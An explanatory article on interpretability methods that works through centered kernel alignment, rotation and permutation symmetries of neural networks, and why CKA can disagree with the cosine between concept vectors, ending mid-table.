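# Centered kernel alignment for comparing neural networks, and why it can disagree with the cosine similarity of concept vectors

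## Comparing what two networks do with the same inputs

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two neural networks arrange the same set of inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for comparing networks, including those trained from different random initial weights. Interpretability researchers often instead choose a concept, such as positive sentiment, find a direction that represents it in each network, and take the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Both scores are used to measure how similar two networks are, but the same pair can have a CKA near 1 and a cosine near 0. The disagreement depends on whether the two networks represent their activations in the same coordinates.

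### Layers, units and activations

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer has a fixed number of units, also called neurons, and for each input every unit produces one number, its activation. A layer with 512 units turns an input into a list of 512 numbers. One can treat that list as a point in a space with 512 axes, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

Suppose someone feeds four sentences to two language models and writes down what one layer of each puts out, with a row for every sentence and a column for every unit. The resulting table is the layer's activation matrix. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of comparison methods, define the representation of a network at a layer as this matrix. (A language model produces a separate list of activations for every token, or word-piece, so researchers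 pick one token per sentence, often the last.) With only two units per layer, the tables might look like this:

| Sentence | Network A, unit 1 | Network A, unit 2 | Network B, unit 1 | Network B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was wonderful | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| The film was wonderful | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| The soup was awful | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| The film was awful | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

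The dot product of two rows is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the two "wonderful" sentences in network A, it is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. Longer arrows give larger dot products, so to compare only directions, we divide by both lengths. The result is the cosine, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. Every arrow in the table has length √5, so the cosine between the two "wonderful" sentences is 3/5, or 0.6. The cosine between the wonderful soup and awful film sentences is −1.

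Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The first principal component is the direction in which the points vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. In network A, unit 1 has a variance of 4 and unit 2 has a variance of 1. The first principal component lies along unit 1, so it accounts for 4/5 of the total variance. In a real layer, the first principal component usually combines many units.

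### Why unit 17 has no counterpart

Before training, a network's weights are set to random numbers, called its random initialisation, which are determined by a number called the seed. In most setups the seed also determines the order of the training data. Two runs with the same seed, code and data can repeat each other exactly. In *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), same-seed runs were bit-identical for the first 199 steps and had their units in the same order, neither of which is guaranteed for runs with different seeds.

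Comparing two networks unit by unit can fail simply because their hidden units are in different orders. If units 17 and 400 of a hidden layer are swapped, along with the weights leading into and out of them, the next layer receives the same sums. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^3498 such reorderings for a small network with three layers of 512 units. They all compute the same function, and only the seed determines which one a training run reaches. For that reason, *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) matches the hidden units of networks trained from different seeds before comparing their weights.

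Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow many other changes besides swaps. Their blocks communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every block reads and adds its output to. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that one can rotate the whole space of these lists without changing what the network computes. A rotation here means any change of axes that keeps all lengths and angles, including reflections and swaps.

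The proof starts by multiplying the embedding table by a rotation Q, so that every token enters the stream rotated. Each block first multiplies the stream by a weight matrix. We build the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, into that matrix, so the inside of the block receives the same numbers as before. We then build Q into the matrix through which the block writes, so that its output is rotated to match the stream. The last matrix, which turns the stream into word predictions, also gets Qᵀ. Between blocks, the network rescales each token's activation vector to a standard length (RMSNorm), and rotation doesn't interfere with this because it preserves length. The predictions are therefore identical, even though the activations in the stream have changed.

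Some models use an older normalisation, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average over all units. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this subtraction singles out the direction in which all units are equal, so rotating the input no longer always rotates the output in the same way. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by first folding the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. Inside a block's feed-forward part, the network applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, so swapping units is harmless but a general rotation would change the result. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) adds that each block's hidden units can be put in any order, independently of the other blocks.

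Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a model with 200 million parameters. The test loss stayed at about 3.02, changing by much less than it does from one seed to another. But they also found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 axes carried extreme values, which would be very unlikely if training treated all axes alike. They mainly suspect Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it rescales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored.

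Later work fits that suspicion. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describes rotating a network's parameters, training it, and then undoing the rotation. Compared with ordinary training, this changes the final model under Adam but not under plain gradient descent. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of their parameters. But even if training favours some axes, networks trained from two seeds need not favour the same ones or put the same information on them, so unit 17 may still have no counterpart.

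In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small public language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, each trained from a different seed. For pairs of seeds, McCann fitted the single rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's. The average distance between these rotations and no rotation was 31.99, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation. At that distance, knowing what axis 17 represents in one model doesn't help predict what axis 17 represents in the other.

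McCann then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a dictionary of directions, on the model from one seed and applied it to the model from another. In the deeper layers, it did worse than always guessing the mean. After the fitted rotation, it recovered 85 to 99% of the variance. The models still differ by more than a rotation, because even after rotation, how strongly a given dictionary entry responded to the same text correlated at only about 0.25 to 0.44 between models, up from almost zero. The models in this comparison are also very small, at 70 million parameters, and McCann did not test any above 10 billion.

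Most hidden neurons in a GPT-2 model have no close match in a GPT-2 model trained from a different random seed. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran 100 million tokens through models trained from five seeds and looked for pairs of neurons that respond to the same inputs. Only 1 to 5% of neurons had consistent matches. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found just under 6% late in training, counting a neuron only if the correlation with its best match exceeded that with its best match in a randomly rotated layer by 0.5. Differences in neuron order alone cannot explain these low figures, because both searches let any neuron match any other.

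### Two questions about a pair of networks

One way to compare two networks is to check whether inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. They do for the four sentences above, because network B is network A after a quarter turn, which leaves the dot products of all six pairs unchanged. Another way is to check whether a concept points in the same direction in both networks. Going from the average "awful" sentence to the average "wonderful" one means moving 4 along unit 1 in network A but 4 along unit 2 in network B, and those two directions are at right angles.

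CKA answers the first question, and it is 1 for this pair. The same-concept cosine answers the second by comparing the two representations' vectors for the same concept, and it is 0 for this pair.

Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a comparison that doesn't change when either network's representation is rotated. They measure how similar every pair of inputs is within each network, then compare the two sets of similarities, rather than matching units. They chose this partly because of what they saw when they plotted small photographs along the first two principal components of a trained image network, and did the same for a second network trained from another seed. The two plots looked alike, so the large-scale arrangement of the inputs had survived the change of seed.

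*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction across neuroscience, cognitive science and machine learning. It separates measuring how far the structures of two systems agree from bringing both systems into a shared space, where they can be compared more directly. Taking the cosine between two systems' vectors for the same concept requires a shared space, and whether one already exists depends on where the two representations come from.

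### Which comparisons share coordinates

Two representations share coordinates if axis 17 of one is also axis 17 of the other, so that a direction can keep its meaning from one to the next. People commonly make five kinds of comparison:

| Comparison | Shared coordinates? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of one transformer | Yes, in the residual stream | Every block reads from and adds to the same list |
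| Two checkpoints (saved stages) of one training run | Yes when close together, less so when far apart | Training moves the weights in small steps, which add up |
| A base model and its fine-tuned version | Largely | Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights |
| Two seeds | No | Each starts from its own random weights |
| Two model families | No | Separate starts, and often different numbers of units |

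The argument behind the rotation proof also applies to layers. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix must all use the same rotation, or the sums in the residual stream will come out wrong. A transformer can therefore use any set of axes, as long as all its layers share it. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) relies on this to compare directions taken from different depths. As a baseline for such comparisons, it gives the spread of the cosine between two random directions, which is centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020 in spaces of 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions.

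A concept's direction can change from layer to layer even when the layers share the same axes. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) tracked a vector for explaining things by analogy across the layers of a Gemma and a Llama model. The cosine similarity between the vectors in adjacent layers was above 0.95 in late layers, but the direction changed quickly in earlier ones.

Checkpoints from the same training run vary in how closely their directions match. McCann compared step 3,000 of one Pythia-70m run with step 143,000, the end of training. A dictionary of directions from one checkpoint failed on the other, with an explained variance of −0.86, where a constant guess at the mean scores 0. A fitted rotation raised this to 0.73. The rotation's distance from no rotation was 16.81, compared with 32 for rotations between seeds. A distance of 16.81 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.72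 between an axis and its rotated version. In a toy transformer, the dictionary transferred between steps 30,000 and 58,000 without a rotation, with an explained variance of 0.90 to 0.95. Individual neurons are also fairly stable during training. Nandan and colleagues found that over 80% of the GPT-2 neurons that had a partner in another seed still had one at later checkpoints.

Fine-tuning usually changes a model less than that. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on four separate tasks with up to 2,000 examples each, and compared the activations for the same text before and after training. The average cosine stayed at 0.96 or higher in all three layers tested. It would be far lower between models with unrelated coordinates. However, a large component common to all inputs can keep the cosine high even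 when finer directions change. When Chopra passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder, the cosine between the resulting feature strengths fell as low as 0.557.

Full instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can greatly change the direction of a single concept vector. Xu compared the analogy vector in seven base models with the one in their instruction-tuned versions. At the same layer, the cosine was 0.31 to 0.55 for Gemma-2, 0.23 for Llama-3.1 and 0.17 to 0.46 for Qwen-2.5. These values are far above those expected for random directions, so the two versions probably still share most of their coordinates, but the concept's direction has changed. Searching all pairs of layers for the best match gives a cosine of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen-2.5, but only 0.30 for Llama-3.1.

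The cosine between concept vectors from different model families may be undefined, because vectors of different lengths have no dot product. Pythia-70m's residual stream has 512 dimensions, for example, while Gemma 3 1B's has 1,152. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) therefore uses a shared set of anchor inputs to transfer directions between models. It expresses a direction from the source models in coordinates based on the anchors, then reconstructs it in a new model from that model's activations on the same anchors. CKA doesn't need this step because it compares pairs of inputs, and both networks receive the same inputs regardless of their widths.

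## How centered kernel alignment is calculated

Network A from the four-sentence example represents sentiment strongly, as ±2, and topic (soup or film) weakly, as ±1. A third network, C, has the strengths reversed, with ±1 for sentiment and ±2 for topic. X is the activation matrix of A, and Y is the activation matrix of C.

| Sentence | X, unit 1 | X, unit 2 | Y, unit 1 | Y, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
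| The soup was wonderful | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The film was wonderful | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| The soup was awful | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| The film was awful | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The nearest neighbour of the wonderful soup is the wonderful film in network A and the awful soup in network C. But in both networks the awful film is farthest from the wonderful soup, so the two arrangements partly agree. Linear CKA, the simplest version of the score, is 0.47 for these two networks.

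### Gram matrices and centring

To calculate it, we first take the dot product of every pair of rows within X. The resulting table is the Gram matrix, written XXᵀ:

| | Wonderful soup | Wonderful film | Awful soup | Awful film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wonderful soup | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| Wonderful film | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| Awful soup | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| Awful film | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

The Gram matrix of Y has 5s in the same positions, but the 3s and −3s are swapped. Both matrices are 4 by 4 because there are four inputs, regardless of how many units each network has.

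Centering means subtracting each unit's average over the inputs. The units in X and Y already have averages of zero, so centering changes nothing here. Real activations often have a large component that all inputs share, and then centering can change the result a lot. Suppose unit 1 were higher by 10 for every sentence in both networks. The differences between sentences would stay the same, but every entry of both Gram matrices would be a large positive number, and the cosine between the matrices would be 0.99. After centering, it would be 0.47 again.

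One can also centre a Gram matrix without going back to the activations, by subtracting the mean of its row and the mean of its column from each entry and then adding the mean of the whole matrix. In matrix notation this is HKH, where K is the Gram matrix, H = I − 11ᵀ/n, n is the number of inputs, I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. Subtracting only the overall mean would not have the same effect, because it doesn't correspond to shifting the activations.

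Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, argued for centring when choosing a similarity function for a classifier. They compared the function's Gram matrix with a matrix of the correct labels, whose entry for each pair of examples is 1 if they share a class and −1 if they don't. In one of their examples, all points of one class are at −1 on a line and all points of the other are at 1, so the classes are perfectly separable. If the classes are the same size and the similarity function adds 1 to every dot product, the uncentred score is only 0.707, while the centred score is 1. When they classified DNA splice sites, the correlation between the score and the classifier's accuracy was −0.45 without centring and 0.95 with it.

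### The inner product and its normalisation

Next, multiply the matching entries of the two centred Gram matrices and add up the products. The first row gives 5 × 5 + 3 × (−3) + (−3) × 3 + (−5) × (−5) = 32. The other three rows give the same, for a total of 128. Dividing by (n − 1)², which is 9 here, gives the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For Gram matrices K and L, the formula is

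HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Gretton and colleagues introduced HSIC in 2005 as a test of whether two variables are independent. On its own it is a poor measure of similarity, because it depends on the size of the activations. If every activation in X doubles, HSIC becomes four times as large.

CKA removes this dependence by dividing by the HSIC of each representation with itself:

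CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

The factors of (n − 1)² cancel. In the example, the squared entries of each Gram matrix sum to 4 × (25 + 9 + 9 + 25) = 272, so CKA is 128/√(272 × 272) = 128/272 = 0.47. This is the ordinary cosine formula applied to the two matrices, each read as a list of 16 numbers.

One can also take the distance between the two centred tables instead of their cosine. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prefer this distance for experiments with limited data because its square, unlike CKA, has an unbiased estimator.

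### The same number from pairs of units

Most software calculates linear CKA from a formula that contains no Gram matrices of inputs at all. To get there, write out the inner product with i and j for inputs, k for units of X and m for units of Y, and change the order of the sums:

Σᵢⱼ (Σₖ XᵢₖXⱼₖ)(Σₘ YᵢₘYⱼₘ) = Σₖₘ (Σᵢ XᵢₖYᵢₘ)(Σⱼ XⱼₖYⱼₘ) = Σₖₘ (Σᵢ XᵢₖYᵢₘ)²

The left side compares pairs of inputs. The right side takes each unit of X with each unit of Y, multiplies their activations input by input, adds these up and squares the total. Those totals are the entries of the matrix YᵀX. The sum of their squares is ||YᵀX||², where ||·|| is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Verma, in *Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in Detail*, reaches the same identity through the rules for traces. Applying it to all three HSIC terms gives, for centred X and Y,

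CKA(X, Y) = ||YᵀX||² / (||XᵀX|| · ||YᵀY||).

In the example, the two sentiment units have a dot product of 8 across the four sentences, and so do the two topic units. The dot product of a sentiment unit and a topic unit is 0, so the numerator is 8² + 8² = 128. XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and YᵀY has 4 and 16, so each has a norm of √(256 + 16) = √272. The denominator is the product of the two norms, 272, and the result is again 128/272.

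The numerator of the second formula is a sum of squares, so CKA can't be negative, although cosines in general can. CKA is 0 only if every unit of X is uncorrelated with every unit of Y. It is 1 only if the two centred Gram matrices are proportional, meaning that one arrangement of inputs is a rotated, rescaled or shifted copy of the other. The second formula can also save a lot of memory. For 10,000 inputs and 512 units, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while XᵀX has about 262,000.

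### Kernels and bandwidth

The word "kernel" in the name refers to the function that measures how similar two inputs are. Linear CKA uses the dot product. Any other valid kernel can take its place in the HSIC formula, and the most common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−||x − x′||² / (2σ²)).

The RBF kernel is 1 when two inputs have identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between their activations grows. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between the inputs' activations, separately in each representation, so that rescaling the activations doesn't change the score.

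For X and Y, the median distance is 4 in both networks. The RBF score then depends heavily on the chosen fraction:

| Kernel | CKA of X and Y |
|---|---|
| RBF, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 0.997 |
| RBF, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 0.73 |
| RBF, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 0.49 |
| Linear | 0.47 |

When the RBF kernel has a very narrow bandwidth, it treats each sentence as similar only to itself. Both Gram matrices then approach the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score therefore approaches 1 for any two networks, as long as each network gives every sentence a different activation. This makes a high RBF score hard to interpret without knowing the bandwidth.

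With a wide bandwidth, the RBF score approaches the linear one. When u is small, exp(−u) is close to 1 − u, so each kernel value is close to 1 minus the squared distance divided by 2σ². Centring removes the constant 1. It also turns squared distances into dot products, because

||xᵢ − xⱼ||² = xᵢ·xᵢ + xⱼ·xⱼ − 2xᵢ·xⱼ,

and the first two terms each depend on one input only, so subtracting the row and column means removes them. What remains is the centred linear Gram matrix times a constant, which the normalisation cancels. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, gives the rate: with σ in units of the median distance, the gap shrinks at least as fast as (ρ/σ)², where ρ is the largest distance between inputs divided by the median distance. A representation with a few extreme outliers has a large ρ and needs a wider bandwidth before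 the two versions agree.

### How variance weights the comparison

Linear CKA can also be written in terms of principal components, and this form shows which parts of a representation determine the score. For each component of X, list the positions of the inputs along it and rescale the list to length 1. Call this list uᵢ, and let λᵢ be the sum of the squared positions before rescaling, which is n times the variance along the component. The centred Gram matrix is then Σᵢ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ. Do the same for Y, with lists vⱼ and sums μⱼ. Since the inner product of the tables uuᵀ and vvᵀ is (u·v)², we get

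CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²).

The term (uᵢ·vⱼ)² is the squared correlation, across inputs, between component i of X and component j of Y. CKA adds up these squared correlations over all pairs of components, weighting each by the product of the two variances. In the example, sentiment has a variance of 16 in X and 4 in Y, and topic has 4 in X and 16 in Y. Each component has a perfect match in the other network, but the match pairs a high variance with a low one, so the numerator is 16 × 4 + 4 × 16 = 128. If the matched components had equal variances, the numerator would be 16 × 16 + 4 × 4 = 272 and the score would be 1.

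Directions with little variance have little effect on CKA. Suppose we set the topic unit of network A to zero, so that this layer no longer distinguishes soup from film. The CKA between the altered layer and the original is 16/√272, or 0.97, even though the deleted component held a fifth of the variance. In general, deleting component k gives a CKA of √(1 − λₖ²/Σλ²) with the original. Because the formula squares each variance λ, the drop in CKA is much smaller for components with less variance. In a layer with two components, deleting one with a tenth of the other's variance lowers the score by about 0.005, and deleting one with a hundredth lowers it by about 0.00005.

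Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) saw the effect in data in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its CKA with recordings from monkeys' brains. For one of the five sets of recordings, the artificial data reached a score near 1 but still let a decoder recover less information than the real recordings did about whether the monkey was attending to colour or to motion. In a smaller test with two components, the noise matched the weaker component only at very high CKA values. It matched that component much earlier when they maximised a score based on Procrustes alignment, which finds the best rotation of one dataset onto the other.

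The same weighting affects comparisons between seeds. Kornblith and colleagues trained small image classifiers from different seeds and found that, in the last layer before the output, the networks shared only about 10 of 64 directions, and there were 10 image classes. The shared directions had the largest variances, so they determined most of the score.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, does not use the variances. It finds the pair of directions, one in each representation, whose activations correlate most strongly across inputs, then the next such pair, and so on. The average squared correlation equals the sum above with every λ and μ set to 1, divided by the number of components in the smaller representation. For X and Y it is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Linear regression from Y to X uses the variances of X but not those of Y. The share of X's variance it predicts is also 1 here.

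Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain the difference between linear CKA and CCA using linear readouts. One assigns a random target value to every input, fits the best linear readout on each network, and measures how well the two sets of outputs agree. Averaged over random targets and normalised, this agreement equals linear CKA if the fitting penalises large weights, and CCA if it penalises large outputs. Reading out a direction with little variance takes large weights, so such directions contribute little to linear CKA.

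### Which changes leave the score alone

Three kinds of change to a representation do not affect linear CKA. Rotating X by an orthogonal matrix Q gives the Gram matrix XQQᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ because QQᵀ is the identity. Multiplying all activations by a number c multiplies the Gram matrix by c², which normalisation cancels. Centring removes any constant added to a unit's activations.

Other invertible linear maps do change CKA. An invertible linear map mixes or stretches the units in a way that another linear map can undo. For example, Y is X with unit 1 halved and unit 2 doubled. The next layer could compensate by doubling the weights from unit 1 and halving those from unit 2, so the two networks could behave identically even though their CKA is 0.47. Copying a unit has the same effect on CKA as scaling it up. If network A had 16 identical copies of its topic unit instead of one, its CKA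 with the original would again be 0.47. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can bring CKA arbitrarily close to 0 for two networks that compute the same function.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, produced a similar case by training. They split an image classifier at one layer, inserted a linear map between the two halves, and trained only this map to keep the classifier's accuracy while lowering the CKA between the activations before and after it. The CKA fell below 0.7, while the accuracy stayed essentially the same. When they used linear maps trained only for accuracy to join separately trained networks of a similar design, the CKA averaged 0.92.

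CKA can change when an invertible linear map is applied to a layer's activations, even though the next layer can undo the map and keep the network's function the same. For this reason, Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a similarity index should stay the same under every such map. Kornblith and colleagues answered with a theorem about indexes that have this property. If X and Y are two representations of the same n inputs, each with at least n units and linearly independent rows, such an index gives X and Y the same score against any third representation.

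The proof constructs an invertible map from X to Y. X has n independent rows of length p, where p is the number of units. If p is larger than n, we add rows that are independent of the first n until the matrix is square, and call it X′. We do the same for Y to get Y′. Both are invertible, so A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and XA = Y. Applying A to X doesn't change the index, so the index can't distinguish X from Y. Centring makes the rows sum to zero, which leaves at most n − 1 of them independent, so the same construction then needs only n − 1 units. With 500 sentences and a layer of 512 units, almost any two networks would score as identical on such an index. Avoiding this requires more inputs than units, and some image networks have layers with more units than their training set has images.

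Their second objection concerns training, and having more inputs would not meet it. A network trained by gradient descent, the standard method, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a direction changes what the network learns from it. The variances are also informative. Distances between activations depend mostly on the large principal components that networks trained from different seeds share, and these distances are useful in practice, for instance for judging whether two images look alike. An index that discards the variances gives two networks that agree only in their largest components the same score as two that agree only in their smallest.

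They argue that rotations are different. Reordering the units is one kind of rotation, so an index has to be unaffected by at least some rotations. Also, if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, training with rotated activations leads to the same range of outcomes as training without rotation. This second argument holds for plain gradient descent but not for Adam, as the rotation experiments in the previous section showed, so it is less clear that an index should treat all rotations as equivalent.

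The list cannot be extended beyond uniform scaling. Every invertible linear map consists of a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis, and another rotation. An index that allowed both rotations and separate stretches would therefore allow every invertible linear map, and the theorem would apply to it.

### The layer-matching test of 2019

Kornblith and colleagues tested the indexes on a question with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a 10-layer image classifier from different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so guessing among the remaining nine would be right about 11% of the time.

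| Index | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| CCA and its variants | 1.4% to 15.1% |

Linear HSIC is linear CKA without the normalisation, and omitting that step reduced the accuracy from 99.3% to 22.2%. Layers with large activations have a high HSIC with every layer, so other layers are wrongly matched to them. Two of the five CCA-based scores are designed to reduce the influence of weak directions. One discards the smallest principal components before running CCA, and the other weights the correlations afterwards, but neither did much better than guessing.

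This result did much to make CKA popular, but it comes from small convolutional networks, and the advantage largely disappeared on transformers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test with ten English-to-German translation models, whose encoders have 12 sublayers, and every index did far better than chance. When they measured activations after each sublayer had added its output to the residual stream, linear CKA identified the correct sublayer 73.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the average squared correlation from CCA and 98.1% for RBF CKA with σ at 0.4 of the median distance. When they measured activations within the sublayer, just after unit-by-unit rescaling, linear CKA reached 95.6% and did better than CCA. The 99.3% result is therefore not evidence that linear CKA is the best choice for comparing residual streams, which most work on concept vectors uses.

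The test also checks only how an index ranks the layers. An index passes if the correct layer scores higher than the others, whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.5 or 0.99 and 0.98. The test therefore doesn't establish what any particular value means, although the same paper reported that trained networks resembled each other much more than they resembled untrained ones.

### Older names and the link to RSA

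Statisticians had used the formula for decades before anyone applied it to neural networks. For centred data, linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier described in 1976 as a general measure of agreement between two tables of measurements. Kornblith and colleagues also equate it with Tucker's congruence coefficient, a measure from 1951 that psychologists use to compare the results of factor analyses.

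Cristianini and colleagues introduced kernel alignment, in work usually dated 2001 or 2002, as the cosine between two uncentred Gram matrices. Cortes and colleagues added centring in 2012. Both groups wanted to choose a good kernel for a classifier, so they usually computed one of the two matrices from the labels. The 2019 paper replaced the labels with a second network.

Neuroscientists separately developed a similar method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues set out in 2008. RSA compares two systems, such as two brains or a brain and a network, by measuring the distance between the responses to every pair of stimuli in each system and then correlating the two tables of distances. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that RSA and CKA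 are largely equivalent. RSA gives exactly the linear CKA if one uses squared Euclidean distances, centres both tables and compares them by their cosine.

This is because, as noted in the discussion of bandwidth, centring a table of squared distances gives −2 times the centred Gram matrix. In network A, the squared distances from the wonderful soup to the four sentences are 0, 4, 16 and 20. Every row and column of the table has a mean of 10, so centring gives −10, −6, 6 and 10, which is −2 times the first row of the Gram matrix (5, 3, −3, −5). The factor of −2 appears in both tables, so it cancels in the cosine, which is 0.47.

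RSA is usually run without the centring, and the results can then differ widely. For X and Y, the cosine between the uncentred distance tables is 0.79, the ordinary correlation over the six pairs of different sentences is −0.04, and Spearman's rank correlation, another common choice, is 0.5. All three are RSA scores for the same two networks, so a published RSA value can't be compared with a CKA value unless we know how the RSA value was calculated.

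Uncentred distance tables also never look completely dissimilar, because all their entries are positive or zero. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) gives an example with three stimuli and two units per system. Linear CKA between the two arrangements is 0, but the cosine between their uncentred distance tables is about 1/3, and no arrangement of three points in a plane can bring it lower. Williams leaves open whether centring is always desirable in RSA. RBF CKA also corresponds to a form of RSA, a recent one that treats all distances beyond a certain size as roughly equal, and the bandwidth sets that size.

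## What the cosine between concept vectors measures

CKA and RSA compare how two networks arrange a whole set of inputs. A concept vector reduces the inputs to a single direction that represents one property, such as positive sentiment. The cosine between two concept vectors therefore depends on the networks, the choice of inputs, and the method used to turn those inputs into a direction.

### Three ways to obtain a concept vector

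The simplest method takes the average activation over inputs that have the concept and subtracts the average over inputs that don't:

v = mean(h | concept) − mean(h | no concept),

where h is a layer's activation for one input. For sentiment in network A, the calculation takes two lines:

average of "wonderful" = (2, 0), average of "awful" = (−2, 0)

v = (2, 0) − (−2, 0) = (4, 0)

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) uses a variant that takes the difference within each matched pair of inputs, centres the differences, and keeps their first principal component as the concept vector. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so one has to set it with labelled examples before the sign of a cosine means anything.

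The second method trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. It classifies an input as having the concept when h·v + b is above zero, and its weights v are the concept vector. Kim and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2018 as concept activation vectors, and usually used randomly chosen inputs as the group without the concept.

Classifier weights and the difference of means can point in different directions. Suppose a concept raises unit 1 and doesn't change unit 2, while unrelated noise moves both units together, with a correlation of 0.9. The difference of means then points along (1, 0). The best linear classifier subtracts some of unit 2 to cancel the noise in unit 1, so its weights point along (1, −0.9), and the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.74. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the two methods on image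 classifiers. They added artificial concepts, such as a printed timestamp, to the images, so they knew how each concept changed the activations. Classifier weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, but the difference of means was closer to the true direction in every layer they tested.

The third method takes a direction from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. The encoder turns an activation into a long list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as Wz + b, where the columns of W are the dictionary. Training uses no concept labels, so researchers label a column afterwards by looking at the texts that activate its feature.

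The columns depend partly on the autoencoder's own random seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of the same GPT-2 model. They counted a column as reappearing in another autoencoder if its cosine with some column there was at least 0.7. The average column reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but a sizeable group reappeared in almost none. Together, the columns in that group covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the autoencoders had divided the same region differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) also found both shared columns and "orphans" with no close match. A low cosine between columns from two networks can therefore come from the autoencoders alone.

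### One concept in two networks, or two concepts in one

People use "concept similarity" for two different quantities. The same-concept cosine compares the vectors for one concept in two representations. It needs shared coordinates because rotating only one of the representations changes it. The between-concept cosine compares the vectors for two concepts within one representation, such as sentiment and topic in network A. Rotating that representation turns both vectors together, so this cosine stays the same.

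To see the difference, we can add a third concept, "good meal", which only the wonderful soup has. In network A its vector is (2, 1) minus the average of the other three sentences, or (8/3, 4/3). Network B is A after a quarter turn, and network C has A's strengths for sentiment and topic swapped. The between-concept cosines are:

| Pair of concepts | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
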